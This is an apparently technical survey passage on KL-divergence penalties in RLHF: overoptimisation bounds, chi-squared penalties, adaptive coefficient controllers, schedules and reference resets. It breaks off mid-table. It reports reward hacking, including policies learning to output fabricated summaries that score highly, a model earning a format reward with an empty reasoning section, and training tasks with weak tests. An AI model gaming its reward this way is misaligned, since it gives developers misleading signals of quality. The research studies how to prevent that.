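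For example, suppose that a response from the reference scores above t with probability t^(−2). Scores above t = 10^6 then occur once in 10^12 responses. A new policy raises the total probability of those responses to 0.001, keeps their relative proportions, and scales everything else down slightly. Its mean proxy reward is at least 0.001 × 10^6 = 1,000. The true figure is about 2,000, because scores above a million average two million under this distribution. The divergence is

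0.001 log(0.001/10^(−12)) + 0.999 log 0.999 ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

Raising the threshold to 10^9 and lowering the boosted probability to one in a million gives the same mean reward for about 0.00003 nats.

If gold reward is sub-Gaussian, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference can differ from it in average gold reward by at most 0.2σ. Such a policy could earn a very high proxy reward while being about as good as the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name refers to the lack of any real gain, since a policy this close to the reference can't be much worse on average.

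No schedule for β fixes the problem, because proxy reward can grow without limit while the penalty shrinks to zero, so the objective has no maximum at any β. Clipping the reward, or bounding it some other way, restores a maximum. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding the reward can introduce its own error where extreme outcomes matter, as for a trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. An optimiser that learns from samples is very unlikely to encounter a response with probability 10^(−12), at least at first. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together. A model with a limited response length also has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can only approximate a heavy tail.

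Light-tailed errors can be harmless, as independent noise is in regressional Goodhart. If the proxy is V + X, where the error X is independent of true quality V, the tilt exp((V + X)/β) factors into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Optimising the proxy therefore changes the distribution of V exactly as optimising V itself would. Kwa and colleagues show that if V and X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

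To see which case applies, they tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama responses and the Pythia model's scores for random tokens were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail.

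Random sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward for 13 nats of divergence, whereas the heavy-tailed construction requires a large gain in reward for little divergence. A stronger search might still find a sequence that gains more reward per nat.

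If reward models have light tails and their error is independent of true quality, there should be no overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues observed it, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that error and quality must be dependent. Overoptimisation can occur even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality V is standard normal, and the error has standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Extremely high proxy scores then come almost entirely from outputs with V in that range, so selecting ever higher scores never brings the average true quality above 1.

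This makes dependence a more likely explanation than heavy tails for the decline observed in experiments. Dependence is also the more hopeful explanation for scheduling, because the objective still has an optimum at each β, and some values of β give better policies than others.

### A budget that grows with the preference data

The σ√(2K) bound takes no account of how much anyone knows about gold reward. Aouad and colleagues add that limit. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer sees M pairwise comparisons. Every policy within K nats of a reference that ignores reward then gains at most

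σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected gold reward is the average. The best possible policy picks the largest of roughly 2pM normal draws, and the expected value of that maximum is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

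Divergence limits the gain up to the crossover, after which the data limit it. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend setting the divergence budget K in proportion to log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would raise it by log 10, or 2.3 nats. They also construct a dataset and a policy that nearly achieve the limit, but the construction compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses. Its corresponding term is log(p√(2M)), which grows by only 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in data. The theory therefore determines how fast the budget should grow with log M only to within a factor of two, and it gives no absolute budget without an estimate of p.

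The bound is also flat past the crossover, so the model explains why gold reward stops rising better than why it falls. If the proxy is each response's expected gold reward given the data, any policy's expected proxy and gold rewards are equal, so gold reward can't fall as proxy reward rises. The observed fall must come from proxies being overconfident about responses outside the data, which the model doesn't include.

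In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had the 70-billion-parameter gold model label 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, adding all of a prompt's comparisons at once. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached.

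That peak closely followed a + b√(log M), with R² between 97% and 99% when labels always matched the gold ranking and 95–96% when noise reversed about a third of them. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, but log M was harder to rule out. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) without noise (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noise.

These fits support the predicted gain but not the budget rule, because Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurred. Their largest best-of-n setting, n = 8,192, reaches only 8 nats, while log M for the full dataset is 12.6. They tested only best-of-n and exponential tilting, so the results can't set a budget for a PPO run. The firmer conclusion is that the budget should probably rise after a large increase in preference data.

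### Penalising large probability ratios more heavily

The weakness of KL is that it charges only the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The chi-squared divergence charges the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1

The two measures can disagree enormously about the same change.

| Policy | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time | 0.08 | 100 |
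| Heavy-tailed construction with t = 10^6 | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 499 |
| Three summaries, KL penalty with β = 0.38 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| Three summaries, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 6.76 | 972 |

Chi-squared is the right quantity for testing whether a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let e(y) be the reward model's error and ε² its mean square under the reference. Rewriting an average over π as an average over the reference and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

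E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref)|e|] ≤ ε√(1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref))

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a version of this for differences between scores, which are all that comparisons can determine. In the three-summary example, ε is 0.126. At β = 0.1, the bound is 3.95, which matches the actual gap between proxy and gold reward. The inequality links average accuracy under the reference to accuracy under the trained policy, which the original argument for a KL penalty did not do.

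Penalising χ² also changes the optimal policy. A response's probability grows exponentially with its score under a KL penalty but linearly under a χ² penalty, which can also reduce the probability of low-scoring responses to zero. If the range of scores is ten times β, the largest possible ratio of a response's probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the reference model is on the order of 22,000 with KL and 11 with the combined χ² and KL penalty that Huang and colleagues use.

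In the three-summary example, a model trained with a pure χ² penalty and a coefficient of 0.15 produces the accurate summary 99.3% of the time, the fabricated one 0.7% of the time and the vague one never. Its gold reward is 0.98, whereas no KL coefficient achieved more than 0.75. Any χ² coefficient from about 0.007 to 0.22 also does better than the best KL penalty, so a schedule could set the coefficient much less precisely. But the same penalty would also hold down the probability of a rare response that deserved its high score.

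Huang and colleagues build the mixed penalty into DPO by replacing log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). With suitable tuning, their method, χPO, is guaranteed to do almost as well as any policy the data cover well. Its shortfall against such a policy π′ shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the average of π′/π_ref under π′. The general guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

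Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. A safe response has reference probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The fourth has the remaining probability and reward 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears among n comparisons, and the reward model may then assign the higher reward to the wrong one. With DPO, a small β shifts the policy so far toward the wrong response that the loss relative to the safe response doesn't shrink as n grows, while a large β leaves the policy too close to the reference. With χPO and β proportional to 1/√n, the loss falls in proportion to 1/√n. In general, the best β depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, and they know of no way to choose it from the data.

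Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar penalty from a different assumption. They suppose only that proxy and true reward have a correlation ρ > 0 under the reference policy. Measuring each reward's gain over the reference in units of its own standard deviation there, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)(proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²(π ‖ π_ref)))

True reward has improved whenever the right-hand side of the inequality is positive. For the χ²-penalised policy in the three-summary example, the inequality guarantees a gain of at least 0.54 in gold reward, and the actual gain is 0.68. For the KL-penalised policy at β = 0.1, the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality does not guarantee an improvement.

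The advantage was much smaller when a language model was trained against a learned reward model, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. At the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered that to 9.16. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27. The χ² runs were steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all, although χ² also worked over a wider range of coefficients.

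For agents that act over many steps, what the divergence compares can matter more than which divergence is used. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies to manage simulated patients' blood glucose under a hand-written reward. Penalising changes in the policy's choice of action, as RLHF does, failed to improve on the starting policy with either divergence. Penalising changes in the states and actions the policy reached cut the shortfall in true reward by about a third with both. The two penalties are equivalent when a language model writes a single response, but they differ when it uses tools or holds a long conversation, because a small change in one choice can alter everything that follows.

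## Changing the KL coefficient during training

A developer can hold the KL coefficient β constant, change it on a preset schedule, adjust it by feedback to keep the policy near a target divergence, or set it to zero. Developers have moved from feedback towards small constants and, for verifiable rewards, towards no penalty. Most direct tests of schedules also use verifiable rewards, where the penalty mainly keeps training stable and responses varied. With a learned reward model, the penalty must also limit how much the policy exploits flaws in the reward model.

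### Steering towards a target divergence

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model against reward models learned from human comparisons. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose the divergence K in advance and used a controller to find β:

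1. Generate a batch of responses with the current policy and estimate its KL divergence from the reference.
2. Compute the relative error e = (KL − K)/K.
3. Clip e so that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
4. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1e, use the new value for the next update, and return to step 1.

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β grows by 2%. A measurement of 60 nats would produce the same increase. While the divergence stays above 7.2 nats, β doubles about every 35 updates. At 6.3 nats, β grows by only 0.5% per update and would take 139 updates to double. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million responses, in batches of 1,024 for the tasks that used targets, or about 1,950 batches. With one adjustment per batch, the controller can double β more than fifty times in a run, so a poor starting value does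 little lasting harm.

The controller can still lower the KL coefficient β too far early in training. A run begins at zero divergence, where the relative error is −1, so β shrinks by 2% per update. If the policy takes 100 updates to reach 4.8 nats, β falls to 13% of its initial value. The policy may then overshoot the target, and β needs 102 updates at the maximum rate of increase to return to its initial value.

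The rule overshoots because each update adds roughly 0.1e to log β. This makes log β a running sum of past errors, which starts to fall only once the divergence is back below the target. Control engineers call this integral control. A PID controller adds one term proportional to the current error and another that depends on how fast the error is changing, and both can damp the oscillation. Lambert traces the idea of adjusting a penalty toward a target back to the original PPO paper of 2017, which included a variant that doubled or halved the penalty coefficient, although that penalty measured change from the previous policy and not from a fixed reference. He also follows the idea forward to Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), who applied full PID control to the penalty multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning.

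The controller also saves developers from having to work out a β that suits their reward scale. β is hard to interpret because its effect depends on that scale, but the controller adjusts for it. If every reward doubles, β settles at twice its previous value and the resulting policy is the same. For a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, that policy has a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so a target of K nats corresponds to β = σ/√(2K). Ziegler and colleagues normalised their rewards to unit variance under the reference, which would put β near 0.29 for a target of 6 nats and 0.22 for a target of 10.

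PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements the rule with three settings: a starting coefficient, a target, and a horizon that controls how quickly β changes. The widely used TRL library had a similar class, but its developers deleted it in a later rewrite, according to Lambert.

### What a divergence target leaves open

Ziegler and colleagues used a KL target of 6 nats for vividly descriptive story continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. Trained with 5,000 comparisons, the descriptive model beat the original model in 86% of human judgements, and the cheerful model did so in 88%. Both targets therefore worked, but these results don't show that either was close to the best.

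The controller cannot help a developer choose the target, because it measures only the divergence. In the three-summary example, gold reward peaks at a divergence of 0.75 nats. A run with that target would end at a gold reward of 0.75, and one with a target of 1.46 nats would end at 0.52, but the controller's error would be zero in both. The proxy reward would be higher in the second run, so a developer who also looked at it would probably choose the worse target.

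How much this matters depends on how well the developer can guess the peak. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO runs, a policy held at half or twice the ideal divergence still gets more than 90% of the available gain. At 7.4 times the ideal it gets none, while at a seventh of the ideal it gets roughly three-quarters. Small differences between reward models can move the peak by a factor of two, so a target carried over from another reward model needs checking against some measure of true quality, even if that measure is impractical to use often.

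KL divergence also counts changes that don't affect quality, such as a preference between synonyms. When it rises for that reason, the controller raises the KL coefficient, which also penalizes useful changes more heavily. The controller targets the average divergence over prompts, so the policy can move far from the reference model on a few prompts while the average stays on target.

A run that holds the policy at a target KL divergence keeps training after reaching it, so it can find policies with a higher proxy reward than a run stopped at the same divergence. In a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, Ziegler and colleagues could compute the best reward possible at a given divergence. After two million responses, their policies were well short of that reward, but longer training closed most of the gap. It is less clear that closing the gap is worthwhile with a learned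 reward model, because the extra proxy reward brought no gain in gold reward in Gao and colleagues' KL-penalty experiment.

### A target for the reward instead

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) proposed constrained RLHF, which uses a different target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes their method and adapts it from several rule-based rewards to a single learned reward model. The adapted version has two stages. The first trains a policy with PPO and no KL penalty, scores it with a gold model during training, and records the proxy reward θ at which the gold score peaks. The second trains a policy to stay as close as possible to the reference while reaching a proxy reward of θ.

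A Lagrange multiplier μ turns the second stage into an ordinary training objective:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + μ(E[r(y)] − θ)

Training increases μ while the expected reward is below the threshold θ and decreases it when the reward is above. Dividing the objective by μ gives E[r(y)] − (1/μ) KL(π ‖ π_ref), apart from a constant, which is the usual objective with β = 1/μ. Constrained RLHF is therefore another feedback rule for β that lowers it while the proxy reward is below the threshold and raises it when the reward is above.

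In the three-summary example, a reward threshold of 0.90 and a divergence target of 0.75 nats select the same policy. But adding a constant to every score shifts the correct threshold and leaves the correct divergence unchanged, so a developer who retrains the reward model has to measure the threshold θ again. An advantage of the reward threshold is that harmless changes of wording don't count toward it, whereas they do count toward a divergence target. The threshold has also been measured using gold scores, while developers often choose a divergence target by habit, though the same calibration run could supply both.

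If penalised runs reach a given proxy reward at a lower divergence, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a threshold measured without a penalty in the first stage would stop the second run somewhat short of the peak. This error is mild because the curve is flat near the peak. The first stage itself is a bigger obstacle, because it requires a complete extra run and gold scores for many of its checkpoints.

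### Holding β constant

For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β instead of using their controller. They set it to 0.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes a method that fits reward differences by regression, stayed within this range on the same Reddit task. With a learned reward model, it used a KL coefficient of 0.05 for its own method, PPO and three other algorithms. Algorithms that share a coefficient can still move different distances from the reference model, so such comparisons may be less even than they look.

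The divergence at which training settles is also sensitive to β. Under the normal approximation, halving β quadruples it. With unit-variance rewards, a β of 0.1 corresponds to 50 nats and a β of 0.03 to more than 500. The approximation is unreliable at such large divergences, and a run of ordinary length would probably stop well before reaching them. With a small constant β, the final divergence therefore often depends as much on the learning rate and the number of steps as on β.

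Changing the KL coefficient cannot fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. The summarisation models trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Human labellers preferred the models' summaries to those written by people in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. The error was in the comparisons, so even a reward model that fitted them perfectly would have learned it.

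### Why the order of values matters

A simple idealised model shows what a schedule can change. Suppose each update raises a response's log-probability in proportion to its penalised reward, with a small step size η:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η[r(y) − β_t log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y))])

If the policy at step t is a tilted reference, π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(λ_t r(y)), then substituting it into the update gives another tilted reference with

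λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(1 − β_t λ_t)

The tilt λ starts at zero, where the penalty has no effect for any β, and grows until it settles at 1/β, the optimum found earlier. If β = 0, λ keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps. For a normally distributed reward, the KL divergence is σ²λ²/2, so without a penalty it grows with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues observed in their unpenalised PPO runs.

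The table applies this to the three-summary example. Each run lasts 10 units of time. One unit is 1/η updates, which is how long an unpenalised run takes to raise λ by one.

| Schedule for β | Final tilt λ | Fabricated summaries | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 10.0 | 98.7% | −1.96 |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.99 | 1.8% | 0.71 |
| 1 for the first half, then 0 | 5.99 | 57% | −0.72 |
| 0 for the first half, then 1 | 1.03 | 0.5% | 0.53 |

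The last three schedules have the same average β but produce very different final policies. Removing the penalty halfway through only delays the course of the unpenalised run, so gold reward still passes through its peak and is falling when the run ends. When the penalty is added halfway through, the policy first overshoots to λ = 5, and the penalty then brings it back past the peak.

In this model every schedule moves the policy along the same family of tilted distributions, so a schedule that does better than the best constant β must benefit from something the model leaves out. The most obvious omission is sampling. A real optimiser learns only from responses that the policy generates. An early penalty can preserve the variety of these responses, but once the policy stops producing some kind of response, a later increase in β may not bring it back.

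These considerations conflict when the reward model is learned. Early in training, the policy's responses resemble the reward model's training data, so the scores are most reliable and the KL penalty is least needed to keep them accurate. A decaying β weakens the penalty just as the policy starts producing responses that the reward model scores less reliably. A rising β strengthens the penalty during this shift, but the policy may lose variety before the penalty is strong enough to preserve it.

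### Decaying schedules

In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested a decaying KL penalty on turning questions into database queries. The policy can take up to eight turns to run draft queries and inspect the database before it answers. A program computes the reward from seven components, the largest of which gives 2.0 of a possible 3.8 points for returning the same rows as the correct query. Using Gemma 4 E4B, the smaller of their two models, they compared GRPO training without a penalty to training with β set to 0.005 from step 0, 0.001 from step 40 and 0 from step 80.

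Without the penalty, the policy's entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell more slowly, to 0.20, and the model kept improving after step 100. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it scored 2.09 points higher in accuracy than the model trained without the penalty. The gain was 1.96 points when the models sampled 16 queries and kept the most common result.

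The greedy advantage is about 32 of the benchmark's 1,534 questions, and another random seed could change it noticeably. More importantly, the experiment supports having a penalty early in training but cannot show that removing the penalty later helped, because it had no run with a small constant β. For the larger, 31-billion-parameter model, entropy started at only 0.17 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 even with the schedule.

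A KL coefficient of 0.005 barely limits where such a run would eventually settle. Before GRPO's normalisation, the 2.0 points for a correct result would multiply a response's probability by exp(400) at the optimum. The benefit must therefore come from how the policy changes during training, most likely because it loses entropy more slowly. With a learned reward model, a penalty this small relative to the score would preserve some variety for a while but do almost nothing to prevent overoptimisation in a long run.

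Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, also reduced β during training, but they replaced the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model with one for diverging from a stronger teacher model. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the teacher had 7 billion parameters. They used a rule to check the policy's answers to mathematics problems. They lowered β linearly from 0.005 to 0.001 over the first 80 steps and held it there.

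The annealed run averaged 57.2% across six mathematics benchmarks, against 56.8% for a constant β of 0.002 and 54.6% for GRPO without a teacher. Most of the gain over GRPO came from the teacher. The schedule added 0.4 points over the constant β of 0.002 and scored higher on five of the six benchmarks. In the training curves, a constant β of 0.005 made responses grow so quickly that many hit the length limit, while a constant β of 0.001 led to too little use of the teacher.

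This result is weak evidence about a penalty towards the starting model, because the two penalties differ at the beginning of a run. A policy that starts at its reference has zero divergence from it, so the penalty has no effect until the policy has moved. A penalty towards the teacher has an immediate effect, because the policy starts far from the teacher, and it moves the policy towards a model that averages 72.5% on these benchmarks. Reducing β over time makes sense with a teacher because a student has less to gain from imitation as it improves, and imitation alone can't take it past the teacher. In RLHF, the reference policy marks the region where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy, rather than providing a better model to imitate, and that region doesn't become less relevant as training continues.

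### Schedules that reverse direction

Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMZERO*, searched for good schedules instead of testing just one. Claude Opus 4.5 examined each run's metrics and training curves, diagnosed problems and proposed new settings. A tree search decided which checkpoints to continue from. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on 5,000 examples from each of four tasks: chemistry, music theory, biomedical search and general science. The rewards were computed for each task and did not come from a preference model.

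The best sequence found for each task had four or five phases, with 13 transitions in total. The search changed the KL coefficient β in 12 of them, more often than any other setting. On the chemistry task, β went from 0.001 to 0.005, down to 0.003 and back to 0.005. The first increase came after the KL loss rose sixteenfold, while responses grew from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens and the validation score did not improve. On music theory, β alternated between 0.001 and 0.002. On the science task, the search raised β after a jump in divergence and lowered it when entropy collapsed.

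The search produced a steadily rising β only on the biomedical task, from 0.001 through 0.002 and 0.005 to 0.01. The resulting model answered 42.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 31.6% before training and 39.0% for the best model from a grid search over constant settings. This result comes closest to testing a rising β, but it doesn't isolate β's effect because the learning rate, sampling temperature, PPO's clipping range and batch size also changed. In the last phase, the learning rate and β both doubled, so the stronger penalty may have mainly limited the effect of larger steps.

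Fang and colleagues conclude that settings like β should be free to rise and fall in response to training. Their transfer tests give mixed support for this. They took the schedule found for music theory, which had reacted to problems on that task, and ran it unchanged on the other three. On science and chemistry it did about as well as schedules tailored to those tasks, scoring 58.3% against 58.5% and 41.3% against 40.5%. On the biomedical task it scored 36.2%, below the 39.0% of a standard recipe with constant settings.

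A second fixed schedule changed only the response length and the number of samples per prompt. It matched the transferred sequence on science, but scored 4.7 points lower on chemistry and 1.6 points higher on the biomedical task. The chemistry result is the best evidence that changing β and the learning rate mattered, though it doesn't show the separate effect of each.

The count of 12 out of 13 also deserves some caution because it reflects a language model's choices about what to change, and each reported sequence had the highest validation score among up to 16 attempts. Selecting by validation score also risks overoptimisation. During the entropy collapse on the science task, the validation score rose slightly while the test score fell.

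In the chemistry run, divergence and response length both jumped before validation scores got worse. A sudden rise in KL without a matching rise in measured quality is therefore a reasonable trigger for increasing β, whatever the source of the reward. With a learned reward model, quality has to be measured independently of that model, since its scores would probably be rising at the same time.

### Removing the penalty

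Several recent recipes for reasoning models and agents set β to zero. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. The TMax recipe for terminal agents also dropped the penalty, which raised the reward but made collapse more severe. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to score every response with a second model.

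In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) train agents that work through a computer's command line, using up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens per attempt, and base the reward on tests of the finished work. Generation and training run asynchronously on separate software, so the token probabilities used in an update can differ from those used to generate the tokens. Lambert says that instabilities increased beyond ten turns and did not occur below five. To address this, the recipe masks tokens whose two probabilities differ too much. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model would not target that mismatch.

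This reason also applies to long agent runs with a learned reward model, but it only shows that such runs need an additional safeguard. Masking limits the gap between the policy that generates the data and the one being updated. Like PPO's clipping, it does not limit the policy's total distance from the reference, which is what takes the policy beyond the reward model's training data.

A second argument for removing the penalty is that it preserves the reference's mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that with any positive β the optimal policy gives correct answers less often than it could, provided the reference is sometimes wrong. For a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise, and a reference that is correct with probability q, the tilted policy is correct with probability

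q exp(1/β) / (q exp(1/β) + 1 − q)

With q = 0.01, this is 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. At the β values near 0.001 that recent recipes use, the shortfall from 100% is too small to measure. If a penalty that small lowers the reward in practice, it must do so by slowing training or adding noise to the updates, because it barely changes the reward at the optimum.

The paper's remedy is to penalise only changes in the relative probabilities of correct responses, which leaves the policy free to abandon incorrect ones. Applying this to a learned reward model would require a cut-off score above which a response counts as correct. In the three-summary example, a cut-off of 1 would work very well, giving a gold reward of 0.99, because the accurate and fabricated summaries would both count as correct and keep their original ratio of 299 to 1. With a cut-off of 1.5, only the fabricated summary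 would count as correct, and the policy would learn to produce nothing else.

Verifiable and learned rewards also differ in how strongly they push the policy to change. Lambert shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on a verifiable reward with GRPO and β = 0 for about a million episodes. The reward climbed, while the divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated without growing steadily. This may be partly because a pass-or-fail reward stops pushing the policy once every response in a group is correct, since all the advantages are then zero. A learned reward model nearly always scores some responses above others, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences, so it keeps pushing the policy to change.

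On-policy training may also keep the model somewhat close to the original on its own. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original model, and that forgetting of earlier skills closely tracks the divergence from that model. This finding is a good reason to worry less about forgetting when β is zero. It is less reassuring when the reward model is flawed, because the nearest high-scoring policy may still exploit an error.

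The most common argument, that checkers are hard to exploit, holds only for good checkers. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to audit their automatically generated tasks, and it flagged 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as leaking the answer. They repaired the tasks, which improves the reward itself and makes a penalty less necessary. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* describes a smaller case in which the model learned to earn the reward for correct formatting with an empty reasoning section. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it with extra formatting tags.

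Removing the KL penalty isn't always safe with a verifiable reward either. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. The paper suggests that the nature of its spatial reasoning problems may be responsible. As in the database experiment, a coefficient this small can't change the optimum much, so it helps by stabilising the updates.

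The argument for removing the penalty when rewards are hard to exploit doesn't apply to a learned reward model. The language model that Laidlaw and colleagues trained without a penalty ended with a much lower true reward than it started with. Gao and colleagues also trained with β = 0, but they had a gold score they could use to choose when to stop. A developer who removes the penalty without such a score has to limit the length of the run or the divergence in some other way, and still has to choose that limit.

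## Moving the reference policy instead of the coefficient

A developer can also loosen the KL penalty without changing β by replacing the reference policy with the current policy partway through training. This reference reset returns the divergence to zero, so the policy can move as far from its new reference as it did from the old one. In theory, a series of resets is equivalent to lowering β. In some experiments with learned reward models, however, resets have worked much better than lowering β, and the reason is still uncertain.

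### A reset as a hidden decay of β

Suppose training proceeds in rounds, and each round brings the policy to its optimum before the reference moves. Let π_0 be the starting policy. Round 1 ends at the tilted reference π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(r/β). Round 2 uses π_1 as its reference, so it ends at

π_2 ∝ π_1 exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 exp(2r/β)

and in general

π_i ∝ π_0 exp(i r/β)

A single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i has the same optimum. The table shows the result for the three-summary example, with β = 1 in every round.

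| Rounds completed | Equivalent β | Gold reward | KL from the starting policy | KL from the current reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −1.96 | 6.76 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the divergence in the training objective, which shrinks even as the policy learns to fabricate almost every time. A developer who resets the reference therefore needs to keep a copy of the starting model and measure the divergence from that as well. The developer also has to choose the number of rounds, because a run with repeated resets never converges.

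The equivalence holds even when rounds stop before reaching their optima, under the idealised model of training used earlier for schedules. In that model, an unpenalised run raises the tilt λ by one per unit of time. A round of length T with coefficient β raises it by (1 − e^(−βT))/β, so k rounds bring it to k(1 − e^(−βT))/β, the same value that a single run of length kT reaches with coefficient β/k. If the rounds are very short, each adds almost exactly T, as a run with no penalty would, so resetting too often effectively removes the penalty.

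Like the schedules for β, resets in this model can't do better than the best constant β.

### Resets in long runs with verifiable rewards

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, reset the reference policy periodically to keep a long training run improving. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with verifiable rewards. They kept a KL penalty with β = 0.0001 because it slowed the decline in entropy, but observed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. To counter this, they copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's stored state, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

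It is odd that such a small coefficient could dominate anything, since it has practically no effect on where training would settle. One possible explanation is how the code estimates the divergence. The estimator is ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref/π, and its derivative with respect to log π is 1 − ρ. Suppose the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.0001 and the reference gives 0.9. Then ρ is 9,000 and the derivative is about −9,000. Multiplying by β gives a gradient term of magnitude 0.9, about the size of a typical advantage. Such tokens would become more common as the policy moves away from the reference, and a reset returns every ratio to 1. This is only a conjecture, since the effect was not measured in those runs.

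The clearest evidence for the reset comes from the end of the first of their eight runs. When they extended that run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When they reset and continued with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. But they reset the reference policy and the optimiser together, so either could explain the improvement. Later resets coincided with new training data, a penalty for answers that never ended, more samples per prompt or a longer context window.

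The full recipe raised average scores by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains don't isolate the effect of the resets, and some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. Liu and colleagues also wanted the policy to move further under rewards they trusted, rather than to prevent overoptimisation.

### Testing the equivalence with a learned reward model

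Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, resetting the reference policy every 200 gradient steps. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. They used it to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries for training the proxy reward models, and later to judge the trained policies' summaries against reference summaries. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the effective penalty does not change as the rewards become more alike.

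| Win rate | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed penalty | GRPO with resets |
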